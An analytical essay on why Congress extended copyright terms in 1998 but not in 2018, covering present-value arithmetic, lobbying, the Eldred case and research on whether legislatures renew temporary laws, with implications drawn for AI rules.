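A longer copyright is worth very different amounts to the author of a new work and to the owner of an old one, because money that arrives decades from now is worth little today. Economists measure this with present value, the sum that would grow into the later payment if someone invested it now. At 7% interest, a dollar due in *n* years has a present value of 1/1.07<sup>*n*</sup> dollars. Adding up a steady income of one dollar a year for *n* years gives

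(1 − 1.07<sup>−*n*</sup>) / 0.07 dollars.

The formula gives $14.20 for 75 years and $14.26 for 95 years. The extra 20 years therefore raise the value of a new work with a 75-year term by less than 7 cents (0.47%), or about 24 days' income.

The owner of a work whose copyright is about to expire gets the same 20 years, but they start at once. With *n* = 20 the formula gives $10.59, so the extension is worth about 10.6 years' income. If both works earn $10,000 a year, the new one gains about $660 and the old one about $106,000. The gain is 160 times as large for the old work because a dollar invested at 7% grows to about $160 in 75 years.

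Akerlof and colleagues reported the same 0.47% for works made for hire, and 0.33% for a book whose author lives 30 years after writing it. They also tried other interest rates. The right-hand column below shows the results of the same formula for an expiring work.

| Interest rate | Gain for a new work with a 75-year term | Gain for a work about to expire |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.65% | 12.5 years' income |
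| 7% | 0.47% | 10.6 years' income |
| 10% | 0.07% | 8.5 years' income |

These figures assume that a work earns the same amount every year, which overstates the extension's value, since most works earn less as they age. Rappaport estimated that about 3.8% of renewed books went out of print each year. If expected income falls at that rate, the new work gains only about 0.03%, while the expiring work still gains almost eight years of its current income.

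The economists concluded that the 1998 Act gave authors almost no extra reason to write, and that extending existing copyrights gave them none. *Seventeen Famous Economists Weigh in on Copyright*, a critique of their brief, faults it for leaving out relevant points. One gap is that the percentages measure how much authors' pay rises, not how many more works they produce in response. A rise of under half a per cent seems unlikely to increase output enough to matter, but the arithmetic alone can't rule that out.

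Supporters of the Act had a different argument for extending old copyrights. Marybeth Peters, the Register of Copyrights, told Congress that income from finished works pays for new ones, and gave the example of Noah Webster, who lived on income from his spelling book while he compiled his dictionary. This is true of a living author with a recent success, but it applies poorly to works from 1923, whose authors were mostly dead or very old. The economists added that a company will borrow to fund any project it expects to be profitable, so a windfall doesn't change which projects it chooses.

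The same arithmetic suggests that owners of old works that still sold would pay for a lobbying campaign. A new author would hardly notice the extension, while the owner of a popular 1920s song could expect a decade's income. Karjala found that nobody came before Congress to ask for a longer term for new works alone. He also noted that Congress left out a severability clause, which would have kept the longer term for new works in force if a court struck down the rest.

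### The lobbying for the 1998 Act

Copyright owners told Congress what they wanted long before the final vote. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Copyright Term Extension Act of 1996* (1996) records that in September 1995 the committee heard from Jack Valenti, who ran the Motion Picture Association of America, the president of the Nashville Songwriters Association, and the composer Alan Menken, who spoke for AmSong, a group of songwriters and their heirs. Music estates also sent statements, including ones from Ginny Mancini, the widow of the film composer Henry Mancini, and E. Randol Schoenberg, a grandson of the composer Arnold Schoenberg.

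Most press coverage concerned the Walt Disney Company, whose copyright in the first released Mickey Mouse cartoon, *Steamboat Willie* (1928), was due to expire at the end of 2003. According to CBS News' *Copyright Extension Bill OK'd*, Disney's political action committee gave money to 10 of the 13 initial sponsors of the House bill and 8 of the 12 Senate sponsors. Its largest gifts to House sponsors, $5,000 each, went to Howard Coble, who chaired the subcommittee on copyright, and Howard Berman, a senior member of the Judiciary Committee. Orrin Hatch, the chief Senate sponsor, received $6,000. On 16 June 1998, Disney gave $1,000 to Trent Lott, the Senate majority leader, who became a co-sponsor the same day.

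Time Warner gave more to some of the same people: $7,000 to Coble and $10,000 each to Hatch and Tom Daschle, the Senate Democratic leader, who was also a co-sponsor.

These donations show that both companies wanted access to the legislators who controlled the bill, but not that money changed anyone's position. Companies tend to give to politicians who already agree with them and to those who run the relevant committees, and Hatch and Coble handled all copyright business. The figure of 10 out of 13 would mean more if we knew how many comparable non-sponsors also received Disney money. Disney also had other business in Congress, including a bill on digital copying that mattered a great deal to the film industry. ProMarket puts Disney's lobbying at $1.5 million in 1997 and its political committee's donations at $800,000 over 1997 and 1998, of which Lott received $1,000. Neither total is specific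 to copyright terms.

No one can compare donations with votes on the final bill either, because neither house took a roll call. On 7 October 1998, the House passed it by voice vote and the Senate by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block by objecting. The Congressional Record (1998) shows that Patrick Leahy, who supported the bill, briefly objected on behalf of a colleague who had a question, but that there was no objection when Lott asked again.

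Senator Hank Brown proposed an amendment to deny the extension to corporate owners, which would have limited its benefits to authors and their families. In May 1996, the Senate Judiciary Committee rejected the amendment by 12 votes to 4 and then approved the bill by 15 to 3. Although supporters had again cited authors' families, the vote on the amendment suggests that most of the committee also wanted companies to benefit, or at least did not mind if they did.

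Researchers disagree about how much Disney mattered. *Disney's Influence on the Enactment of the Copyright Term Extension Act* (Kamboj, 2018), a master's thesis that draws on interviews, calls Disney the primary lobbying organisation. *Who Framed Mickey Mouse?* (Rosen, 2024) argues that songwriters' heirs and their advocates took the lead and that Disney was one member of a broad coalition. *The Steamboat Willie Smokescreen* (Rosen, 2025) adds that the early push came through ASCAP, the music-licensing society, and that Disney was not among the groups that pressed for the longer term of 1976.

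The dates support Rosen's account of who started the campaign. The Los Angeles Times' *Disney Wins Big in Battle to Keep Company Icons* reports that Disney did not firmly decide to seek a new law until 1996, a year after senators had introduced the bill and held a hearing on it. Songwriters' families also had more reason to hurry, because copyrights on songs from the early 1920s were expiring every year, while Mickey Mouse was protected until 2003. Disney still had a lot at stake, since at 7% interest an extension that starts in five years is worth about seven and a half years' income. Its chairman, Michael Eisner, lobbied Lott in person in 1998. The songwriters probably started the campaign, and Disney probably helped get the law passed.

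Opponents were better organized than Olson's theory would predict. The American Library Association asked its 54,000 individual members to call their legislators, and Karjala wrote to the Senate committee on behalf of 45 law professors. But they lacked an ally like Representative James Sensenbrenner, who had tied the extension to the restaurants' music exemption. "If they want to separate the two issues, it won't happen," he said.

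The two groups got very different concessions. Restaurants and bars smaller than 3,750 square feet no longer had to pay for the music they played from radio and television, and larger ones were exempt if they used no more than six loudspeakers. Libraries and archives could now copy a published work during the last 20 years of its copyright, but only for preservation, scholarship or research. They could do so only if the work was not on normal commercial sale and they could not buy a copy at a reasonable price. The Senate committee's 1996 version had also covered teaching and all non-profit educational institutions, but the final Act dropped teaching and covered those institutions only where they functioned as libraries or archives.

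Ochoa (2010), in *Limits on the Duration of Copyright*, applies Olson's reasoning to the 1998 Act and estimates its cost at about $2.58 per registered voter. This is probably too low, since Justice Stephen Breyer used the same study by Rappaport and expected several billion dollars in extra royalties over the 20 years. Even $3 billion, though, is only about $24 per voter.

### Europe's longer term

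Supporters justified the Act differently, arguing that Europe had extended copyright first. In October 1993 the European Union (EU) directed its members to adopt a term of the author's life plus 70 years by 1 July 1995. Rosen traces the longer term partly to extra years that European countries had granted because of the two world wars, and partly to the effort to give all members the same rule.

The directive also required members to apply the "rule of the shorter term", under which a country protects a foreign work only for as long as the work's own country does. If the United States had stayed at life plus 50, an American novel would have entered the public domain in France 20 years before a French novel by an author who died on the same day. The Senate Judiciary Committee estimated that American copyright industries had sold about $40 billion abroad in 1994, much of it in Europe. When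 a congressman asked Peters in 1995 why the new term should be 70 years and not longer, she said it was "because Europe has gone that way".

Matching Europe explains the size and timing of the extension better than lobbying alone does. Copyright owners would presumably have welcomed 20 more years at any time after 1976, but Congress took up the idea only after the EU had acted. But matching Europe doesn't explain everything in the Act. Breyer pointed out that the new American term for works made for hire, 95 years from publication, did not match the European terms, which ranged from 50 years to life plus 70. The terms matched only for works created after 1977 by named authors, and the works whose owners were asking for the extension were much older.

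Supporters could answer that the longer term would also bring American owners of old works more money from European consumers. Akerlof and colleagues accepted this, though they described the money as a windfall. To secure it, Congress had to make American readers and listeners pay for another 20 years too.

The European and lobbying explanations are best treated as one account. The Los Angeles Times reports that the European decision persuaded Disney to seek a law, because the company could now argue that it was defending American artists against a disadvantage abroad. Copyright owners already had a motive to seek longer protection, and the directive gave them a respectable argument and a specific term to ask for. The 1998 Act is therefore consistent with the interest hypothesis, though a well-organised group may have to wait many years for an opportunity.

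The rule of the shorter term penalised countries with less protection, which put pressure on them to match the longer foreign term. AI duties create no such pressure. A firm that sells in Europe must meet European duties whatever its home country requires, so it gains little if its own legislature copies them. It may instead ask the legislature to match a foreign delay.

### The challenge in Eldred v. Ashcroft

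Eric Eldred published public-domain books online, and the 1998 Act made him wait another 20 years for works he could have used. He and others who relied on the public domain sued, with Lawrence Lessig as their lawyer. The Constitution lets Congress grant copyrights only "for limited Times", and to promote "the Progress of Science". In the eighteenth century, "science" meant knowledge generally.

The challengers accepted that life plus 70 years was a limited time for a new work, but they objected to lengthening copyrights that already existed. They argued that the term in force when an author obtained a copyright should be its limit. Otherwise, they said, Congress could get around the Constitution's time limit by granting one limited extension after another. They counted eleven extensions in forty years.

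The Supreme Court rejected the challenge by seven votes to two in January 2003. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for the majority that "limited" meant confined within bounds, not unchangeable. She relied on the practice since 1790 of treating old and new copyrights alike, and wrote that nobody had shown a constitutionally significant way in which the 1998 Act went further than earlier extensions. The Court required only that Congress have a rational basis for the law, and found one in the European directive, longer lifespans and the hope that owners would restore old films.

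Ginsburg addressed the count of eleven in a footnote, where she accepted the government's description of the nine interim laws as placeholders that the 1976 Act had absorbed. On that view, Congress had made only two lasting changes in about 90 years. Both counts are accurate, but the larger implies a new extension every three or four years, and the smaller implies one every few decades. The smaller count is the better guide to how often Congress decides to lengthen copyright. The nine interim laws show how easily Congress repeats a temporary measure while it puts off a decision.

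Breyer's dissent relied on the economists' arithmetic. At 7% interest, a 95-year copyright is worth 99.8% as much as one that never ends, so he considered the new term virtually perpetual. He calculated that a 1% chance of earning $100 a year for 20 years, starting 75 years from now, is worth less than seven cents today. He weighed that small gain against the burden of keeping old works under copyright. Only about 2% of copyrights between 55 and 75 years old still earned anything, but anyone who wanted to use the other 98% would still need permission from owners who might be impossible to find. A brief he cited from the American Association of Law Libraries (2002) and other groups reported that clearing rights for one electronic archive had taken about a dozen hours per item.

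Ginsburg replied that, by the same calculation, the earlier Acts would also fail. The 1976 term was worth 99.4% of a perpetual copyright, the 1909 term 97.7% and the 1831 term 94.1%. She doubted that the framers had thought "in terms of the calculator rather than the calendar". This is a good answer to the claim that 99.8% is too close to perpetuity, because any fairly long term comes close at a 7% discount rate. It is a weaker answer to Breyer's point that the last 20 years brought authors almost nothing while imposing real costs on everyone else, which remains true whatever the 1909 term was worth.

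Breyer also quoted members of Congress who had asked why copyright should end at all. Berman, who may well have been joking, had said at a hearing that Congress could make "a permanent moratorium on the expiration of copyrights". The majority gave these comments little weight because the Senate committee had stated in its report that the Constitution ruled out unlimited protection.

### Whether a court could restrain repeated extension

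The majority left a little room for a future challenge. It did not say how long a limited time could be, and it noted that nothing in the case suggested an attempt to evade the constitutional limit. A series of 20-year extensions would be much harder to challenge than a perpetual copyright, which would plainly fail, because each extension would have an end date and its defenders could cite the earlier ones.

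The Court's reasoning may even make later extensions safer. Ginsburg wrote that because Congress had always given existing works the benefit of longer terms, authors could reasonably expect any future extension as part of the original bargain. Music contracts already assigned rights under extensions that Congress had not yet passed. The House committee reasoned similarly when it recommended the seventh interim law in 1971.

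Justice John Paul Stevens, the other dissenter, proposed that Congress be allowed to lengthen copyright for new works but never for existing ones. Judges could apply this rule easily, without deciding how many years are too many, and it would end repeated extensions. Its main drawback is that it would cast doubt on the 19 years Congress had added in 1976, on which many owners had relied. Stevens thought the Court could protect that reliance separately. Karjala suggested a milder approach, striking down the 1998 Act but letting Congress try again with better reasons for lengthening the term of new works. Breyer's approach would have required judges to weigh the costs and benefits of each extension, which the majority considered a job for Congress.

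Even a stricter court would have struggled to rule on the interim laws in time. The Supreme Court decided *Eldred* more than four years after Congress passed the 1998 Act, but most of the interim extensions lasted only a year. Unless a judge had suspended an interim law at the outset, Congress would have replaced it before the case ended.

Courts have less basis for intervening when a legislature keeps renewing or postponing an AI rule than when it extends copyright. The challengers in *Eldred* could at least point to the words "limited Times". The US Constitution doesn't similarly require a regulatory duty to begin or end on its original date, so a challenge would need some other ground. After the *Eldred* ruling, only Congress would decide whether works from 1923 got a third extension in 2018.

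## Why Congress did not extend copyright again in 2018

Copyrights on works published in 1923 expired at the end of 2018, and on 1 January 2019 a year's worth of published works entered the US public domain for the first time since 1998. No member of Congress had proposed another extension, so Congress never voted on one. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Past Legislation*, which lists copyright bills by title, includes four called the Copyright Term Extension Act in the Congress that passed the 1998 law and none in the 115th Congress of 2017 and 2018.

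Several people who knew the history had expected a fight. The law professor Peter Jaszi told a Senate panel in 1995 that 20 more years would be a down payment on "perpetual copyright on the installment plan". In *What Didn't Happen*, he says he is glad to have been wrong. Rosen quotes a 2013 Washington Post article that called a new lobbying push "almost inevitable". The Conversation article *Shouldn't there be a time limit on Mickey's copyright?* also assumed that owners would lobby the 115th Congress, though with more difficulty than before. Past extensions were a poor guide even to the next decision about copyright, so we should be more cautious about applying them to AI rules.

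Works have continued to enter the public domain every January. *The Great Gatsby* entered in 2021, the last Sherlock Holmes stories in 2023 and *Steamboat Willie* in 2024. The works of 1929 followed in 2025, which put everything published in the 1920s in the public domain (Jenkins and Boyle, *Public Domain Day 2025*, 2025). Works from 1930 entered in 2026, and those from 1931 are due on 1 January 2027.

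### What the parties said in January 2018

The journalist Timothy B. Lee asked both sides about their plans a year before the first copyrights expired. His article for the technology site Ars Technica, *Why Mickey Mouse's 1998 copyright extension probably won't happen again* (Lee, 2018), quotes the Recording Industry Association of America as saying that an extension was "not something we are pursuing". The Motion Picture Association of America said only that it was not aware of any legislative proposals, which left open whether it would have liked one. Lee presumed that many of its members would gladly accept a longer term.

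The Authors Guild went further and opposed an extension, because many of its members benefit from older works in the public domain. It added that it would probably support a return to the author's life plus 50 years "if it were politically feasible". The Authors League of America, the Guild's parent body, had helped request the second interim extension in 1965, so part of the coalition that had sought earlier extensions now opposed a new one.

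Only the Guild explained why it wasn't seeking a longer term, so the explanations below are mostly inferences from circumstances.

### The 2012 protests and the new opponents

The most common explanation is that copyright owners expected to lose a fight over another extension. In October 2011, members of the House introduced the Stop Online Piracy Act, which would have made internet providers block sites accused of promoting piracy. Wikipedia and thousands of other sites blacked out their pages in protest in January 2012, and Congress dropped the bill. Law professor David Post argues in *The Public Domain is So Hungry* (The Volokh Conspiracy) that the protests surprised members of Congress, who had assumed that nobody outside the copyright industries cared about copyright.

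The timing fits, since according to Lee, Congress regularly strengthened copyright before 2012 and then reached a stalemate. But the claims about what owners were thinking come from their opponents. Daniel Nazer of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, wrote that Hollywood "likely knows that the public would fight back", and Techdirt, in *Copyright Maximalists Throw In The Towel On Term Extension*, interpreted the associations' statements the same way. Both had campaigned against the owners and had reason to credit the campaign. The 2012 bill also threatened websites that people used every day, whereas a longer copyright term would only have delayed access to works that were not yet free, so it is hard to know whether as many people would have protested an extension.

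Opponents of longer terms were stronger than in 1998. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group founded since then, had called for shorter ones in testimony for a House hearing on copyright terms (Public Knowledge, 2014). Librarians and law professors had campaigned against the 1998 Act, but no large industry shared their objection. *In 2024, Mickey Mouse Will Finally Enter the Public Domain*, an article in a New York University law journal, exaggerates when it says there was no organised opposition in 1998. It suggests that Google now provides the industry opposition that was missing then.

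Google and its peers could easily outspend the copyright industries. Rosen reports that in April 2024 Google's parent company had a market value of over $2 trillion, about ten times that of Disney, while the largest record company was worth about $54 billion. We don't know whether technology firms would have spent heavily to fight an extension, because there was no bill to oppose. Rosen also points out that companies training AI on creative works are not waiting for the copyrights to expire. They argue that fair use already allows the training, so the expiry date may matter less to them than their interest in old works suggests.

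Digital libraries have a more direct stake because distributing free works is a large part of what they do. The Washington Examiner's *Two decades ago, Congress bowed to corporate interests on copyright* (2019) reports that Google Books and HathiTrust, a university-run digital library, had works from 1923 ready to release on New Year's Eve. The Internet Archive, another digital library, marked the 2026 release with celebrations and a short-film contest (Internet Archive's *Welcome to the Public Domain in 2026*).

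Jaszi argues more broadly that the internet changed the debate. For decades after the first interim extension, he thinks, both sides argued mainly about whether books and concerts became cheaper when copyrights ended. Then search engines, scanners and editing software let ordinary people find old works and make new things from them, and people began to see the public domain as a source of material. In Olson's terms, more people now each had something noticeable to lose.

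Jaszi calls his essay speculation, and he has little direct evidence that this change affected Congress or the owners. But he mentions unpublished focus groups from 2001, in which "freedom" and "choice" seemed able to beat "piracy" and "property" as campaign themes.

### Whether owners had less to gain

Owners seem to have had about as much financial reason to want an extension in 2018 as in 1998, although they may have wanted one less. For the owner of an expiring work, another 20 years would have had the same present value, measured in years of income, as it did then. Disney was in almost the same position, with *Steamboat Willie* again about five years from expiry. Rappaport had expected the works about to start expiring to bring owners hundreds of millions of dollars a year by 2017. His projection may have been wrong, but it suggests that a good deal of money was still at stake.

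The income from particular works may have fallen, however. Disney has offered *Steamboat Willie* free on YouTube since 2009, which suggests that it earned little from selling the film. The character is worth far more, and Disney can partly protect that value through trademark law, which stops others from using a name or image in a way that misleads buyers about who made a product. A trademark can last as long as its owner keeps using it. The Associations Now article *Why the U.S. Public Domain Might Start Growing Again* quotes the writer Cory Doctorow, who had expected Disney and other companies to rely on trademarks as their copyrights expired.

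Trademark can't explain the change by itself, because Disney had trademarks in Mickey Mouse in 1998 and lobbied anyway. Trademark also does little for a songwriter's heirs, since it doesn't stop anyone from performing or recording the song. Songwriters' families had probably started the 1990s campaign, so we still need to know why they didn't start another.

Rosen thinks copyright owners had found a more urgent problem than the length of copyright. Under a 1998 law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, online platforms are generally not liable for infringing uploads they don't know about, as long as they remove them when an owner complains. Owners say this means they have to keep reporting new copies as they appear. When the Copyright Office asked for comments on the rule at the end of 2015, it received over 92,000. The Senate Judiciary Committee held hearings in 2020, and senators introduced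 a reform bill in 2022.

This is good evidence of what owners wanted from Congress, although the 92,000 comments didn't all come from them. Unpaid copying can reduce the income from a company's entire catalogue, while a longer term protects only the income from its oldest works. But other priorities hadn't stopped owners from seeking a longer term before. In 1998 the film industry lobbied for both the digital copyright law and the longer term, and got both in the same month.

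### The lack of a longer foreign term to match

Both lasting extensions followed a longer foreign term, but by 2018 Europe had not lengthened its term again. Mexico protected works for life plus 100 years, but Creative Commons, in *Is Copyright Term Extension Finally Done?*, reports little interest in raising the subject in the North American trade talks. Most countries were still at life plus 50. After the United States left a proposed Pacific trade agreement, the remaining members suspended a clause that would have required some of them to add 20 years to their terms.

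American owners therefore couldn't repeat their argument from the 1990s that European rivals had better protection. Unlike the explanation based on the 2012 protests, this one also accounts for the lack of a serious campaign in the 1980s, when renewed copyrights were already expiring. But the pattern is based on only two extensions, and the owners didn't mention foreign copyright terms in any of their 2018 statements.

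### The recordings law of 2018

The same Congress did pass a law that gave owners new rights in old works. When Congress created a federal right in sound recordings in 1971, it left older recordings to a patchwork of state laws. A bill called the CLASSICS Act proposed a federal right to royalties when digital services played these older recordings. The right would last until 15 February 2067, whatever the recording's age.

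In May 2018 a group of law professors objected that, under the CLASSICS Act, a recording from 1923 would have 144 years of protection (Equal Citizens' *Classics Act IP Professors Letter*, 2018). C-IP2, a centre at George Mason University, replied in *Despite Professors' Misleading Rhetoric, CLASSICS is a Big Win for Everyone* (2018) that this was not an extension, because existing law already allowed state protection until 2067. The centre was right about the date, but the bill would still have created a new federal right with an unusually late expiry.

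The Senate reached a compromise, which became law on 11 October 2018. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Music Modernization Act* (2018), recordings from 1923 to 1946 are protected for 100 years from publication, those from 1947 to 1956 for 110 years, and later ones until 2067. A recording from 1925 therefore entered the public domain in January 2026, about 41 years earlier than under the original bill.

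The record shows that people objected to this bill's expiry date and that the date was then changed in the direction they wanted, whereas no such record exists for the copyright extension that Congress didn't pass. Owners still asked Congress for more protection after the 2012 defeat. They got new royalties, but opponents got earlier expiry dates for most of the period covered.

The two outcomes suggest that extensions stop when an organised group objects to the later date itself, or when owners no longer gain enough to press for it. Restaurants delayed the 1998 Act, but they wanted to play music without paying for it, so Congress could satisfy them and still add 20 years. An unrelated concession like this is less likely to satisfy people who want copyrights to expire sooner. For an AI law, it would help to know whether any organised group wants to keep the existing date, and how much firms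 would still gain by moving it.

The lack of an extension in 2018 counts against a broad version of the renewal hypothesis, in which each extension makes the next one likely. It fits the pending-reform hypothesis, since Congress was not preparing a general revision with longer terms. It is a weak test of the interest hypothesis because copyright owners never publicly asked for another extension. They may have no longer wanted one, or they may have feared losing, and both explanations are consistent with the hypothesis.

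### Proposals since 2018

The main proposals to change the general term since then would have shortened it. In May 2022 Senator Josh Hawley introduced the Copyright Clause Restoration Act, which would have cut the term to 56 years. TheWrap reported that he said he wanted to take away the "special privileges" of Disney, which he accused of pandering to "woke activists". House members introduced bills with the same title in June 2022 and January 2023, but Congress passed none of the three.

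Shortening existing copyrights is legally harder than lengthening them. Stanford law professor Paul Goldstein told Bloomberg Law that shortening them would deprive owners of property without due process, especially if Congress singled out a class of companies (*'Steamboat Willie,' Josh Hawley, and Copyright Terms*, 2022). Hawley's bill would also have conflicted with the Berne Convention, which requires a term of at least the author's life plus 50 years. The Authors Guild's preferred rollback would have cut terms to that minimum. These barriers help explain why Congress can stop extending copyright terms without later shortening them.

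The U.S. Copyright Office's *Legislative Developments*, which covers bills up to June 2026, lists none whose title suggests a longer general copyright term. A broader bill could contain such a clause, but public debate has also moved to other copyright issues. A House hearing on 30 June 2026 dealt with online piracy and unauthorised AI replicas of people, according to Legis1's *House Committee Weighs Copyright, AI and Anti-Piracy Web Reforms* (2026). *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) discusses the Congress that meets in January 2027 and focuses on whether AI companies may train models on copyrighted works.

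Law360's *Bipartisan Legislation Floated To Fight Foreign-Website Piracy* describes related House and Senate bills that would let courts order internet providers to block foreign piracy sites, a narrower version of the idea that caused the 2012 protests. If Congress passes them without similar protests and copyright owners still don't ask for longer terms, fear of the public will look like a much weaker explanation for why Congress did not extend copyright in 2018.

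## How often other temporary laws are renewed

None of the main studies of temporary laws gives a general renewal rate. Researchers have counted the temporary laws a parliament passes, estimated whether an expiry date helps a bill pass, and asked the public whether they would keep an existing rule. Evidence about what legislatures do when a law is due to expire comes mostly from individual laws, and the outcomes vary widely. Congress renewed a tax credit for research 16 times but let the assault weapons ban lapse at its first expiry date.

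### Temporary laws in Israel

The broadest count comes from Israel's parliament, the Knesset. In *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, Bar-Siman-Tov reports that temporary laws made up 3.49% of the laws passed by the first Knesset and 15.41% of those passed by the nineteenth. Most of the temporary laws he studied had expired, contrary to the common belief that laws with sunset clauses rarely expire.

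This is good evidence against near-automatic renewal, at least in Israel. But the share of laws that have expired can be higher than the share of renewal decisions that were refusals, because a law can be renewed several times before it ends. Gersen gives the example of the US law that authorised independent counsels to investigate senior officials. Congress passed it in 1978 for an initial five years and renewed it several times before letting it lapse. It would count as an expired law, even though most of the decisions about it were renewals.

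Some temporary laws also expire because nobody needs them any more. Israel's first temporary law, in 1949, let the Speaker of the Knesset exercise the president's powers while the president was abroad, according to *The political turmoil*, Kotler Hadari's 2020 report for the Israeli news site Shomrim. We can learn little about AI rules from the expiry of a law like that, because AI rules deal with a continuing activity. A more useful renewal rate would cover only laws that somebody still wanted to keep.

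Kotler Hadari also describes temporary laws that lasted well past their first expiry date. The Knesset has extended the state of emergency declared in 1948 every year since. In 2020 it let the security service track citizens' phones for 21 days to slow the spread of COVID-19, then extended the power until January 2021. A measure from 2011 that let local authorities charge residents for security was still up for extension in 2020, when one member complained that "the temporary has become the permanent". These examples show that repeated extension happens in Israel too, but a journalist looking for abuses would choose them, so they don't outweigh Bar-Siman-Tov's finding.

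Bar-Siman-Tov told Kotler Hadari that renewal is psychologically easy because members can tell themselves that the Knesset has already approved the law once. *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures* (2020) reports a survey experiment that supports this. Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues asked 1,206 Jewish Israelis about a policy of using physical force to interrogate terrorism suspects. They told some that the policy was new and others that it had been in place for between six months and five years. Of those told it was new, 59.2% approved of it, compared with 74.8% of those told it already existed. How long it had supposedly existed made no significant difference.

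Of these studies, this one supports the renewal hypothesis most directly, because the policy was the same and only its history changed. Motsenok and colleagues attribute the gap to status quo bias, the tendency to prefer what is already in place. They also note that respondents may have taken a proposal to continue the policy as a sign that it had worked. The respondents were ordinary citizens whom nobody had lobbied, and a majority supported the policy even when it was new. Status quo bias would change the result of a vote only when support for a new rule was somewhat below half.

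### Whether an expiry date helps a bill pass

Legislators often add an expiry date to a law to win over opponents, who get another chance to end it when that date arrives. If this works, many temporary laws could not have passed as permanent ones, and their opponents will still be there at renewal. We might therefore expect temporary laws to face more resistance at renewal than ordinary laws would if they had to be passed again.

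*Sunsets and federal lawmaking* (Fagan and Bilgel, 2015) tested whether expiry dates help bills pass, using a random sample of 1,025 bills from the 110th Congress (2007 to 2009). About 31% had a time limit, and 13% of those became law, compared with 5% of the permanent bills. These figures imply that slightly more than half of the sampled bills that became law were temporary, so Congress commonly passes temporary laws.

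The gap between 13% and 5% doesn't by itself show that time limits help bills pass. Bills that fund existing programmes, for example, often have time limits and would have a good chance of passing anyway. Sponsors may also add an expiry date because a bill is in trouble, which would make time limits look less helpful than they are. To account for this, Fagan and Bilgel used the number of children each legislator had, which they assumed affected the choice of an expiry date but had no separate effect on whether the bill passed.

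This method gave an average estimated effect of 60%, but only about 20% for the bills that had an expiry date. If the 60% is a relative increase, a bill with a 5% chance of passing would have an 8% chance with a time limit, and other differences between the bills would explain the rest of the gap. The method depends heavily on the assumption about children, but legislators with more children may also be older, more senior or more conservative, and any of these could affect a bill's chances directly.

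Evidence from Israel is similar. *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation* (Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit, 2019) found that government bills with sunset clauses passed significantly more often than government bills in general. It also found that the government used temporary laws to overcome objections in the Knesset and within its own ranks. Some members said they would support a law if it were temporary but oppose it if it were permanent.

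An experiment in the United States found a weaker and more lopsided effect. For *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, Underhill and Ayres (2022) recruited 1,639 adults online in autumn 2019 and gave each one a proposed law to read. The law dealt with either drug overdoses or Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and came in a liberal, neutral or conservative version. The liberal overdose law would have legalised supervised drug injection sites, while the conservative one would have increased penalties for possession.

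The researchers also varied whether and how the law would expire. One version had no expiry date. Another expired after five years unless Congress renewed it, and a third expired after five years unless the health department certified that it had worked. Respondents rated their support on a seven-point scale.

Neither kind of expiry date increased support overall. Both increased support for the conservative laws, mainly among liberals, but neither made conservatives more willing to accept liberal laws. Underhill and Ayres caution that the study was too small to give firm results for liberals and conservatives separately, and that they ran many statistical tests without correcting for how many they ran. The respondents were also not legislators, who bargain with one another and know more about what happens to temporary laws.

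The experiment and the study of Congress could both be right, because an expiry date may help a sponsor win over a few reluctant legislators without changing public opinion. Both studies help explain why legislatures pass temporary laws, including temporary AI rules, but neither followed any law to its expiry date, so they are not evidence about renewal.

### Gersen and Kysar on what renewal achieves

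Legal scholars disagree about whether temporary laws are a good idea, and the dispute is partly about what happens at renewal. Gersen favours them mainly because they give legislators time to learn. When legislators first act on a new problem, they may know little about it, and the public may be overreacting to a recent disaster. A temporary law lets legislators respond at once and decide later, with better information, whether to continue it. He compares this to venture capital, where investors finance a young company in stages and can stop if it does badly.

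Gersen also thinks repeated votes make lobbyists more honest. An industry that needs a law renewed must ask legislators for help again, and they can punish it if it misled them the first time, whereas one that has won a permanent law may not need them again. He acknowledges that these benefits disappear if legislators give temporary laws less thought because they are temporary. If the first decision was right, a second vote wastes time and gives opponents another chance to end a good law.

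Kysar (2011) argues in *Lasting Legislation* that legislators seldom learn much from renewal votes. They can ignore new information and vote as they already intended, and they don't need an expiry date to correct a mistake. In 1993, for example, Congress wrote into law a ban on HIV-positive foreigners entering the country. The law had no expiry date, but Congress removed the ban in 2008 after scientists had agreed that such travel posed little risk. The correction took 15 years, however, and an expiry date might have forced an earlier vote.

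Kysar argues that expiry dates mainly benefit lobbyists and members of Congress. An industry that wants to keep a tax break has to organise again before each deadline, so it pays lobbyists more and gives more support to the legislators who control the renewal. Frequent contact may also make legislators more loyal to the industry rather than making the industry more honest.

Some arithmetic, which builds on Gersen's comparison of temporary and permanent laws, shows what an industry might pay for. Suppose a law is worth the same amount to an industry every year, and let δ be the present value of a dollar due in a year. If the law lasts five years, the industry expects a renewal with probability *p* each time, and a lapse is final, the temporary law is worth this fraction of a permanent one:

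(1 − δ<sup>5</sup>) / (1 − *p*δ<sup>5</sup>).

At 7% interest, a five-year law with no chance of renewal is worth about 29% as much as a permanent one to the industry it benefits. With an 80% chance of renewal each time, it is worth about 67%. The industry stands to lose the difference if the chance of renewal disappears, so a legislator who threatens to block renewal has bargaining power, but much less if nobody believes the threat. If Kysar is right, legislators should therefore want renewal to be likely but never certain.

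Eyal-Cohen (2021), in *Unintended Legislative Inertia*, raises a serious objection to the idea that legislators keep laws temporary in order to keep collecting support. If they did, they would rarely let these laws expire or make them permanent, since either step ends the arrangement. Yet Congress does both quite often. It made a temporary tax credit for rare-disease drugs permanent in 1997, and a 2012 law made 82% of President George W. Bush's tax cuts permanent. She argues instead that a temporary law creates supporters and habits that make it hard to remove, even if nobody planned this. Her explanation is close to the renewal hypothesis, although she accepts that some temporary laws expire.

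Budget rules also give Congress a reason to set expiry dates. Its official cost estimates cover a fixed number of years, so a tax cut that ends early looks cheaper. Kysar reports that fewer than two dozen tax provisions had expiry dates in the early 1990s and more than a hundred did about a decade later. Congress may choose such a date to lower the estimated cost, without meaning to reconsider the policy.

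People can also come to expect renewal. In 2004 Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a low tax rate for a limited time. Kysar describes how Congress's tax estimators added $1 billion to the projected cost because they thought companies would keep later profits abroad while waiting for another such break. Copyright owners similarly expected another interim extension because they had already received several, but the tax estimators predicted this expectation after a single temporary law.

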